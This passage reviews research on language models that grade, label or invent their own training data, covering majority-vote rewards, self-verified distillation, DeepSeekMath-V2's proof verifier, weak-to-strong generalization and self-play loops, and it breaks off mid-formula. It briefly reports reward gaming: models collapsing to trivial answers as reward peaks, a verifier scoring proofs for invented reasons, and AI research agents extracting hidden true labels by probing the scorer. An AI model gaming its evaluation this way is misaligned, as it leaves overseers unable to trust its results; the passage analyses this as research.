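*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of letting a language model reward itself. Yuan and colleagues argued that a reward model trained on human preferences may be limited by human performance, and that it can't improve along with the generator because developers freeze it. They therefore had Llama 2 70B grade its own responses to instructions and trained it with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. After three rounds, it outperformed Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval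 2.0, a leaderboard for following instructions. They report that it also got better at grading.

Those models are now several generations old, and three rounds on one model are little evidence of when improvement would stop. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that such methods focus on following instructions and perform poorly in mathematics.

For questions with a short final answer, a model can grade itself in a simpler way. It answers the same question many times, and the most common answer serves as a pseudo-label. Answers that match it get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses this reward in a reinforcement learning loop, taking a new vote from the current model at every step. According to the paper, the reward should be useful as long as the majority answer is right more often than a single answer (a positive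 generation-verification gap).

That condition applies to the average over all questions, but the loop acts on each question separately. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. This is the limit in the sharpening table above.

In practice the outcome can be worse than that limit, because one network answers all the questions and can get full agreement by always giving the same answer. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), majority-vote training briefly improved the model, but then its accuracy collapsed to near zero, while the reward quickly reached its maximum. The model's responses also became very short, and in one example it reasoned correctly but gave "0" as its final answer.

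*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested how common such failures are with two rewards, majority votes and self-certainty, which measures how confident the model is in its own output. Under prolonged training, every combination of model and subject failed except one. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, which remained stable on mathematics with majority votes but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. A Llama model got worse with both rewards even as its training reward rose. The specialised model may have lasted longer because its most common answer was more often correct, though this is a guess.

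*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works. It lists studies in which such training collapsed or reinforced the model's existing preferences, and others suggesting that some gains came from test questions the model had already seen or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

### One round of stricter checking

A more recent result looks much better for self-grading. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, took Qwen3 models that had already been through extensive training and gave them tens of thousands of questions in mathematics, science and programming, without the answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and put each solution through three checks:

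1. It guessed from the solution alone what the question had been, then compared its guess with the real question.
2. It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
3. It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model ran each check five times and had to approve the solution every time. Lee and Liang then fine-tuned the model on the approved solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and a 2025 Harvard-MIT tournament.

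| Method | AIME | Harvard-MIT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3 | 39.3 |
| Training on its solutions without checks | 62.3 | 41.0 |
| Training after a simple correctness check | 64.7 | 43.7 |
| Training after all three checks | 69.3 | 46.0 |
| No training, all three checks on each test problem | 68.0 | 45.3 |

Lee and Liang summarise this as a gain of 16.7 points, which is the sum of the gains on the two tests. The average gain is 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The 8-billion-parameter model's average gains in these fields ranged from 2.7 to 5.0 points, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model's from 2.1 to 4.4.

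More than a quarter of the gain in mathematics came without any checking. In programming, the model improved when trained on checked solutions but got worse when trained on unchecked ones. Unchecked solutions did less harm than in Nakamura and colleagues' OLMo-2 experiments, probably because the model was answering human-written questions rather than writing free text, and because Lee and Liang had removed incomplete solutions.

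The study covered only one round of training, so it doesn't contradict the collapses under prolonged training. In the last two rows of the table, the trained model did about as well with a single attempt as the original did when it wrote up to eight solutions to each test problem and checked them all, which took up to 168 calls to the model. This suggests that training had already achieved most of the improvement that checking could provide, so a second round would help only if the trained model had become a better judge, as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma did, or found new solutions worth selecting.

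Lee and Liang's loop also had some access to correct answers. They saved several versions of the model during each run and chose among them by their scores on other tests with known answers. This signal is much weaker than grading every solution, but it would protect against a collapse like the one majority-vote training produced, because a developer could go back to an earlier version. Lee and Liang also had no oracle run, so their gains can't be compared with what the correct answers would have added.

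### Where checking is no easier than answering

A model can check an answer in mathematics or logic step by step, but it can't do this with a fact it has to remember. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) asked when models are better at confirming facts than at recalling them. They invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. They then tested whether each model could supply the answer and whether it could tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

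The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and with more training most of them could do both. When the researchers then trained them on unrelated facts, recall dropped sharply while recognition declined more slowly. A gap between recognition and recall can therefore come from forgetting as well as from incomplete learning.

Davidson and colleagues found the same stages in commercial models by asking about events that get different amounts of coverage online. The models could usually recall and confirm recent share prices. Few people write about winning lottery numbers, and the models could not reliably do both for any year. Basketball scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled the score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. By the formula at the start of this section, selecting among its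 own answers would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers supplied the wrong scores, and a model is probably more likely to accept its own wrong guesses.

A self-graded loop gains little on facts the model hardly saw in training, because the model accepts right and wrong answers to them at similar rates, so $a-b$ is close to zero. It also gains little on facts the model knows well, because its answers are already right. Raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed their accuracy at recalling or confirming facts.

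Models can misjudge answers when the facts change over time. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but accepted both as correct, because nothing in the new data showed that the old one was wrong. Commercial models made a similar mistake with weekly music charts. They were more likely to accept a wrong song for a given position if it had held that position a week earlier or later than if it was another top-ten song.

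## A classifier retrained without new human labels

A model can grade its own answers without human labels, but it may judge too poorly to improve. Developers can instead train a classifier on human labels and later retrain it on model-generated labels. Retraining it this way tests link A, the assumption that a classifier is no better than its human training data.

### When label errors cancel out

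Combining many labels cancels independent errors but not shared ones, as with the annotators' majority vote in the first section. Suppose people label many kinds of proof as valid or invalid, and 30% of their labels are wrong. The classifier gives each kind of proof its most common label.

The errors might be spread evenly, so that every label has a 30% chance of being wrong. Or they might be concentrated in a quarter of the kinds of proof, which contain a flaw that people tend to overlook. If people mislabel 90% of those proofs and 10% of the rest, 30% of the labels are still wrong. The table shows how often the classifier is right.

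| Labelled examples of each kind | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| 25 | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 75% |

When the errors are concentrated in a quarter of the kinds of proof, most of the labels for those kinds are wrong, so the classifier's accuracy stops at 75%. A real network tends to treat similar examples alike, even though it doesn't sort proofs into kinds, so its random errors partly cancel in the same way.

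### How DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to check proofs

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to retrain a classifier without new human labels. Their model, *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. They wanted to move beyond answer keys, which can't be used to grade a proof.

An earlier DeepSeek model answered 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of its proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw got 0.

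The classifier is a language model that reads a problem and a proof, without a reference solution. It lists the errors it finds and then gives a score $s'$. Shao and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{format}}\times(1-|s'-s|)$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output contains both an analysis and a score, and 0 otherwise. If the expert gave a proof 0, a classifier that gives it 0.5 earns half the reward.

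The classifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score for an invented reason. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also grade some of the analyses, and used these grades to train a second classifier, the meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported errors exist and whether they justify the score. They multiply the reward above by the meta-verifier's grade, so an analysis whose errors are all invented should now earn nothing.

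On held-out proofs, the average quality of the classifier's analyses, as graded by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The higher grades may not reflect better analyses, because the classifier had been trained to get high grades from the meta-verifier.

Shao and colleagues then used the finished classifier as the reward model for a generator. They had noticed that the generator tended to rate its own proofs correct even when the classifier easily found flaws, so they had it assess each proof it wrote, with 76% of the reward depending on the proof and 24% on the assessment. For a proof that deserves 0, an accurate assessment can earn 0.24, while rating it perfect earns nothing.

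### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with an automatic procedure:

1. The classifier writes $n$ independent analyses of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each analysis that reports errors $m$ times. The analysis stands if a majority of these checks confirm it.
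3. If at least $k$ of the analyses that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no report of an error stands, the proof gets a 1. The developers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure supplied all the new labels. Shao and colleagues say the labels agreed well with expert judgement but don't give a figure.

A hypothetical case shows why the meta-verifier is necessary. If the classifier reports a nonexistent error in 5% of its analyses of valid proofs, the chance of at least one false report in 64 analyses is 96%. A procedure that took the lowest score would therefore fail nearly every valid proof. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms a false report 20% of the time, a majority of nine checks does so only 2% of the time, and the chance of failing a valid proof drops to 6%. With $k = 2$, it drops to 0.2%. These figures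 assume that the errors are independent.

The other danger is that every analysis misses a real error. The table gives the chance of this, again assuming independence.

| Chance that one analysis finds the error | 1 analysis | 8 analyses | 64 analyses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.4% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the classifier finds an error in one analysis out of ten, a label based on 64 analyses will almost certainly be right. Retraining on such labels should teach the classifier to find similar errors more often in a single analysis. The classifier can therefore improve without new human labels, and the generation-verification gap can stay open while the generator improves.

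The bottom row covers proofs whose errors the classifier never finds. Each gets a 1, and the classifier then trains on it as an example of a valid proof. The meta-verifier can protect valid proofs by rejecting false reports of errors, but it can't catch missed errors, because its prompt has it accept any analysis that reports no errors, even if the proof contains obvious ones. The generator also gets full reward for these flawed proofs, so more rounds could make them more common.

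### Results graded by experts and by the system itself

Experts graded the competition proofs, but the model's own final classifier graded two of the other tests.

| Test | Grader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another |
| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| 91 unpublished problems | Its own classifier | Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
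| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | Its own classifier | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |

The self-graded results are weak evidence because the comparison favours DeepSeekMath-V2. Unlike GPT-5 and Gemini, it was trained to score well with this kind of classifier.

The expert-graded results are much stronger. The best human score on the same Putnam was 90. For each problem the experts marked as fully solved, the model's proof had also passed all 64 checks by its own classifier. But these scores took a lot of computation, since for each problem the model started with 64 proofs, wrote 64 analyses of each and revised the best ones up to 16 times. Shao and colleagues don't report how well the model would have done without the last two training rounds, so it's unclear how much the automatic labels contributed.

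Two rounds are also too few to show whether the classifier would keep improving or start to amplify its blind spots. The process depended on human work throughout, since people wrote the competition problems and the scoring rules, and the classifier began with expert labels.

The case is evidence against a human ceiling on the generator, at least for competition proofs, but it is weaker evidence about link A because the experts could still grade everything the model wrote. A person who can recognise a correct Putnam proof may be unable to produce it in an exam. Shao and colleagues have shown that a classifier can probably keep up with an improving generator without new labels, but not that it became a better judge than the experts it learned from.

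### Shared blind spots in later systems

*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a test in which another DeepSeek model graded DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs on the harder half of IMO-ProofBench, a set of olympiad-style problems. The average over 64 gradings was 73.8, which is 11.9 points above the human rating. A different way of combining the grades gave 57.7, which is 4.2 points below it. Averaging 64 grades removes most of the random error, so the 11.9-point gap must be almost entirely a consistent bias towards leniency.

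In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely reused DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design to train one of three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system officially entered IMO 2026, where the graders gave it 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It received full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two.

During the contest, the system's own classifiers put its score at about 32. Afterwards, a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it roughly the same score. The points above the official score all came from the two problems where the official graders found almost nothing of value. Models from four companies overrated the same proofs, which Moshkov and colleagues describe as a "shared blind spot".

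They also tested different panels of classifiers on 300 proofs from a development run. Each version of the model judged each proof eight times. The jury's verdict was the standard of correctness, so these figures don't count errors that the classifiers share with the jury.

| Panel | Full marks needed | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
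| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement-learning and fine-tuned | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement-learning and fine-tuned | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

The fine-tuned version accepted eight incorrect proofs. The reinforcement-learning version rejected six of them, but the general version rejected only two. Adding a classifier therefore helps to the extent that its errors differ from those of the others.

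The remaining two proofs got full marks in all 24 judgements. One had only a minor gap. The other claimed a best possible value that an explicit counterexample refutes, and the jury gave it zero. No voting rule on this panel could have caught this error. Under the automatic procedure in DeepSeekMath-V2, such a proof would probably enter the training set labelled as perfect.

The strictest panels also reject about four in five correct proofs. During a search this mostly slows the system down, because it can keep revising a correct proof it has rejected. In a labelling procedure it could skew the training data towards proofs that are easy to check. Moshkov and colleagues didn't test this, since they trained their classifiers only once.

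### Cheaper labels and outside checks

Other developers keep a small amount of human checking or replace it with a different outside source. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), models label about 20,000 proofs, and people audit the labels one slice of the data at a time. In the slices that passed, the labels matched human judgements 94.3% of the time on average. The audit took under 100 hours, compared with at least 1,200 to label everything by hand. An audit like this can catch a blind spot that the models share, if the people don't share it.

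*QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small proof-writing model, gives its grader a marking scheme for each problem, information that DeepSeekMath-V2's classifier didn't have. The scheme is only a guide, so valid proofs by other methods can also earn full marks.

*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label proof steps without human annotation. A model writes each proof in both ordinary language and Lean, and the method uses the Lean version to label every step of the ordinary-language version. This produced 152,000 labelled steps. After training on them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model labelled 74.7% of held-out proof steps correctly, up from 48.2%. The same model reached only 60.3% when trained instead on PRM800K, an existing set of human step labels.

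That comparison somewhat favours the Lean labels, because the test proofs came from the same project. But the Lean-trained classifier also did better on three of four outside tests. A classifier evidently isn't limited by human labels if it can learn from something more reliable. But Lean checks proofs exactly, so this result supports an open loop, not a classifier that improves on its own judgements.

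### Strong models with weak teachers

A classifier may also outgrow its labels because it already knows more than the labeller. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by fine-tuning strong models on labels from much weaker ones. They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong model with true labels}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

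If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the same strong model trained on true labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher exactly would have a PGR of zero.

When a GPT-2-level model taught GPT-4, the PGR on language tasks was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when Burns and colleagues added a training-loss term that favours confident predictions. Their explanation is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge from pre-training, and the labels mainly show it which knowledge to use. They point out that the teacher's errors depend on the example, which makes them much harder to deal with than random noise, as in the right-hand column of this section's first table.

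The results were worst for reward modelling, which is the classifier's job in RLHF. Burns and colleagues also warn that abilities beyond the human level might be harder to bring out than human-level ones, because GPT-4's pre-training data contained plenty of human-level work.

More recent methods select which labels to keep. *DC-W2S* (2026) does this for a classifier of reasoning steps in biology. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to estimate from a teacher model's internal state whether the teacher's answer was right, and kept only the answers with the highest estimates. On multiple-choice questions, the teacher was right 52.6% of the time. Training a much larger student on the kept answers raised its accuracy from 79.4% to 87.1%, compared with 87.0% when it was trained on true labels.

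On chess puzzles, they also used each student as the teacher of a larger one. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that the largest model (14 billion parameters) solved.

| Training labels | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| From the smallest model, unfiltered | 38.1 |
| From the smallest model, filtered | 44.1 |
| From a chain of students, unfiltered | 39.1 |
| From a chain of students, filtered | 48.2 |
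| True solutions | 40.0 |

The filtered labels beat true ones mostly because of which puzzles the filter selected. About 5% of the filtered labels from the smallest model differed from the official solutions, though some of these were good alternative moves. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the differing labels with the official solutions, the score fell slightly, from 44.1% to 43.6%. The method worked less well in another family of models, where the largest student reached 41.5% with filtered labels and 54.5% with true ones.

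The filter learned from puzzles with known solutions, so this chain still depends on outside labels. It uses them to train the filter instead of the student, much as DeepSeekMath-V2 used expert grades to train its meta-verifier.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues worked on the task where Burns and colleagues had done worst, judging which of two chat responses people would prefer. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents then developed their own methods and reached 0.97 in five days.

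This figure is probably optimistic. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and some used this to extract the true labels by changing the prediction for a single example and checking whether the score went up. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect this was because they failed to get a good enough signal from the model, not because the method can't work at that scale.

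### A judge trained on deliberately worse answers

A developer can also get labels from the way the examples are made. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model to judge chat responses without human preference labels. They began with about 20,000 human-written instructions. For each one, a model wrote a normal response, then wrote a similar instruction and a good response to that. The second response is fluent but answers a different instruction, so it should be the worse response to the original.

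The judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, compared each pair up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning before each verdict. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept one explanation that led to the expected verdict, or dropped the pair if there was none. They fine-tuned the original model on what they had kept and used the new model as the judge for the next round. They did this five times.

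| | Accuracy on RewardBench | Agreement with people on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Round 1 | 83.9 | 79.0 |
| Round 2 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| Round 3 | 87.5 | 78.9 |
| Round 4 | 87.7 | 77.5 |
| Round 5 | 88.3 | 78.9 |

On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, the judge scored above the 85.6% that the same model reached when Wang and colleagues trained it on human preference labels. But a different kind of classifier trained on those labels scored 88.8%, so the comparison depends on the training method as well as the labels.

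The judge learned more than how to spot answers to the wrong question. All the instructions were reasoning tasks, yet its accuracy on safety comparisons rose from 69.2% to 91.5%, while its accuracy on reasoning rose only from 78.5% to 81.0%. Most of the total gain came in the first round. Later rounds can't correct the judge's most consistent mistakes because the method drops the pairs that it always gets wrong.

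On MT-Bench, the judge's agreement with people hardly changed. The judge may not have become better at this kind of comparison, or its score may already have been close to the highest possible, since people often disagree with each other about which response is better. Cunningham's objection to tests that treat human answers as correct applies here too.

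## A model that invents its own problems

DeepSeekMath-V2 labelled new proofs without experts, but people still wrote the competition problems. Any fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the solver learns to answer them all, so some newer loops have a model write the problems too. A problem writer and a solver, often two roles of the same model, take turns. The solver trains on its answers, and the writer usually trains too, with a reward for problems of suitable difficulty.

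A model that invents its own problems still needs a way to determine which answers are right. The main experiments have used a Python interpreter, a vote among the solver's own answers, or passages from documents.

### Answers from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, have one language model write short Python programs and then reason about them. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output, and the solver has to work out one of them:

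- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that produces the output is correct.
- **Induction:** The solver sees a short description and half of a set of input-output pairs, and writes a program that must also work on the other half.

Python computes the correct output, so the problem writer never supplies it. The system discards programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs when run twice.

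The writer's reward depends on $p$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if $p$ is 0 or 1, and $1-p$ otherwise. It is therefore highest for tasks that the solver rarely manages, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. The reward is 0.9 for a task that the solver manages one time in ten, and 0.5 for one that it manages half the time.

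"Zero data" here means the loop uses no human-written problems or solutions. It began with one program that returns its input unchanged, and Zhao and colleagues say it could have started without even that. But the models had already trained on large amounts of human text and code.

The table compares 7-billion-parameter models trained this way with models trained on problems people collected. Some started from the general version of Qwen2.5 and others from its coding version.

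| Starting version and training | Collected examples | Programming | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, none | | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| General, Absolute Zero | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| General, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coding, none | | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coding, Absolute Zero | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coding, AceCoder-Rule | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
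| Coding, PRIME-Zero | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Zhao and colleagues emphasise that their best model beat the best earlier one by 1.8 points on average, but the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. Among models that started from the general version, the one trained on 57,000 collected examples beat theirs by the same margin. Most of the competing models had also trained on only one of the two subjects, which puts them at a disadvantage in a combined average. With Llama-3.1-8B, Absolute Zero raised the average from 16.0 to 19.2, and training on collected problems raised it to 20.5.

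Still, the loop came close to these results without any collected problems. Its tasks were all about code, yet it improved mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, probably because the models learned to make better use of mathematics they already knew from pre-training. Larger coding models gained more. The average score rose by 5.7 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for the one with 14 billion.

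Training the problem writer helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the general model reached 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full method. The writer's prompt normally includes some earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. Removing those tasks lowered the score to 43.8, so variety seems to have mattered more than the difficulty reward.

### Answers from a majority vote

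Python can't check an ordinary mathematics question without a known answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's majority vote instead. They make two copies of a base model, one to write questions and one to answer them, and train each while the other stays fixed. The solver answers every question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If a share $\hat p$ of the answers match that label, the question earns the writer

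$$1-2\left|\hat p-\tfrac12\right|$$

minus a penalty for repetition. To calculate the penalty, the system groups questions with similar wording and subtracts the group's share of the batch. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies of each other, each of them loses 0.25.

The writer then produces 8,000 questions. The solver answers each one ten times and trains on the questions where three to seven of its answers agree. "Zero data" again means no outside problems or answers after pre-training.

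The weakness of this reward is that $\hat p$ measures agreement rather than correctness. A clear question that the solver answers correctly nine times out of ten earns 0.2, while an ambiguous question that splits the answers evenly between two readings earns 1. The filter removes questions with very little agreement, many of which are probably faulty, but it also removes those with the most agreement, whose labels are the most likely to be right.

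The table shows average mathematics scores after three rounds. The OctoThinker models are versions of Llama with additional training.

| Model | Start | With an untrained writer | With a trained writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 29.3 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Most of the gain seems to have come early. Huang and colleagues report that after one round, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 3.7 points higher than it did with an untrained writer, and the 8-billion one 1.5 points higher. That puts them at about 48.7 and 53.6, close to their scores after round 3. However, the paper's figures aren't entirely consistent, as it also gives final scores of 49.1 and 54.7 for these models.

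Performance eventually declined with further rounds at every model size tested. The 0.6-billion-parameter model performed best after the first round, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds before declining.

The accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels also fell, from 79% to 63%, according to *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025). One would expect this from the reward, because as the solver improves, the writer has to find harder questions to keep the answers evenly split, and on harder questions the most common answer is more often wrong. Each wrong label then rewards a mistake the solver already tends to make. This is consistent with the decline in performance, although other changes in the questions could have contributed.

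*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) studied a different loop, in which the problems got larger each round, and checked its labels against reference answers. On problems in Bash, a command language, labels taken from direct answers were right 7.9% of the time in round 1 and 0.5% in round 3. Labels composed from the answers to smaller problems were much better, but their accuracy also fell, from 90.6% to 80.6%. On a grid route-finding task, composed labels were 99.1% correct in round 1 and 93.8% in round 12, while every direct label was wrong.

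### Answers from documents

In SPICE, the problem writer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents, then writes a question and takes the answer from the passage. The solver sees only the question. Liu and colleagues argue that loops without documents stall partly because the writer and the solver have the same information, so the problems become simpler and more repetitive. A passage gives the writer information that the solver may lack, and the label no longer depends on the solver's vote.

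In one example, the passage gave the sizes and distances of the Sun and Moon. Early in training, the writer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it generated a problem about an imaginary planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse. To find the distance to the star, the solver had to set up and solve an equation with two ratios.

SPICE needs no human-written questions or labels, but it does use documents written by people, so it isn't a zero-data method even in the sense used by the other two papers. The answers can also be wrong, because the model extracts them itself and might misread a passage.

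Liu and colleagues ran their own versions of Absolute Zero and R-Zero for comparison, along with a loop in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions. The table gives the average score on 11 tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Starting model | Start | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed larger writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
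| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the highest average on each of the four models, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On 19 of the 44 tests behind these averages, its score is identical to the best of the others, and that many exact ties are unlikely to be a coincidence.

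Liu and colleagues also ran their method without documents on the 4-billion-parameter model. Its score rose from 35.8 to 40.7, compared with 43.9 with documents in the same experiment, so about 60% of the improvement didn't require documents.

The results for Absolute Zero and R-Zero are also close, even though Absolute Zero gets exact answers from Python and R-Zero relies on a majority vote, which can be wrong. Absolute Zero did slightly better on three of the four models here, but R-Zero scored higher on all four in Huang and colleagues' own mathematics tests. The two methods train on different kinds of problem, so these results don't isolate the effect of their classifiers. They do suggest that errors in the vote don't cancel the benefits of practice within a few rounds.

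### How difficult the problems should be

SPICE's reward also favours problems that the solver gets right half the time. It depends on the variance of the results, which is $p(1-p)$ for right or wrong answers and is highest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The table compares the three formulas, leaving out the repetition penalty. For R-Zero, the first column is the share of answers that match the most common one.

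| Successful attempts | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Liu and colleagues tried all three rewards within SPICE on the 4-billion-parameter model. The average score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own. It was 41.4 with a simpler reward, which is the same for any problem that the solver sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong.

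Even odds are preferable partly because they are the most likely to produce the mix of right and wrong attempts that reinforcement learning needs. A very low success rate can also mean that the question is faulty. Absolute Zero's reward may do less harm in its own setup than in SPICE, because Python guarantees that every Absolute Zero task has a correct answer.

### Starting from random parameters

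Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE all start from models trained on a great deal of human writing, so it's hard to tell how much their loops teach the models new abilities rather than bring out ones they already had. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by starting from two networks with random parameters. One writes programs in a minimal language that can in principle express any computation. The other, the learner, trains to predict the programs' output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. Every string of instructions runs, so the first network can't make a syntax error.

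The researchers first considered rewarding programs for output that was hard to predict. But a program can always make its output harder by inserting random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They chose a different reward after trying several on small models:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla_\theta L(y;\theta_e),\; P_e\odot(\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}-\theta_e)\right\rangle\right|$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the learner's parameters in round $e$, and $\theta_{\lfloor e/2\rfloor}$ is its parameters after half as many rounds. The gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ measures how the error on output $y$ changes with the parameters, and $P_e$ adjusts for differences in step size between parameters. The reward is high when learning from $y$ would move the parameters in a similar direction to the learner's recent training. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and the gradient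 from random bytes should be mostly unrelated to the learner's past progress.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on natural data, which it had never trained on. They measured the loss in bits per byte, where lower is better and assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values gives a loss of 8. The table shows the results for learners with 1 million parameters. For comparison, they trained one group of learners on random programs and another with the full method, except that they shuffled the rewards among the programs in each round.

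| Data | Random programs | Shuffled rewards | Actual rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.96 | 5.34 |
| C source code | 7.92 | 4.79 | 4.16 |
| Melodies | 7.09 | 3.26 | 2.20 |
| 8-bit audio | 3.93 | 2.91 | 2.27 |
| Small pictures | 7.83 | 7.14 | 5.96 |
| DNA | 3.02 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The learner had clearly picked up patterns that also occur in text, music and pictures, but it was nowhere near able to read. Predicting from English character frequencies alone would give a loss of roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per byte.

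Shuffling the rewards removes the information about which programs were useful, but the method still achieved about three quarters of its full improvement on text and more than a third on pictures. Other parts of the method, such as mutating old programs and keeping a varied collection of them, may account for much of that improvement. As with Absolute Zero, rewarding the problem writer helped, but it didn't produce most of the gain on text.

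By round 512, the loop's programs had produced Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared in 164 million random programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds. The trained learner could also work out simple rules from examples, such as adding two numbers or reversing a string.

To see whether more computation helps, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the loss to

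$$L(C)=E+AC^{-b}$$

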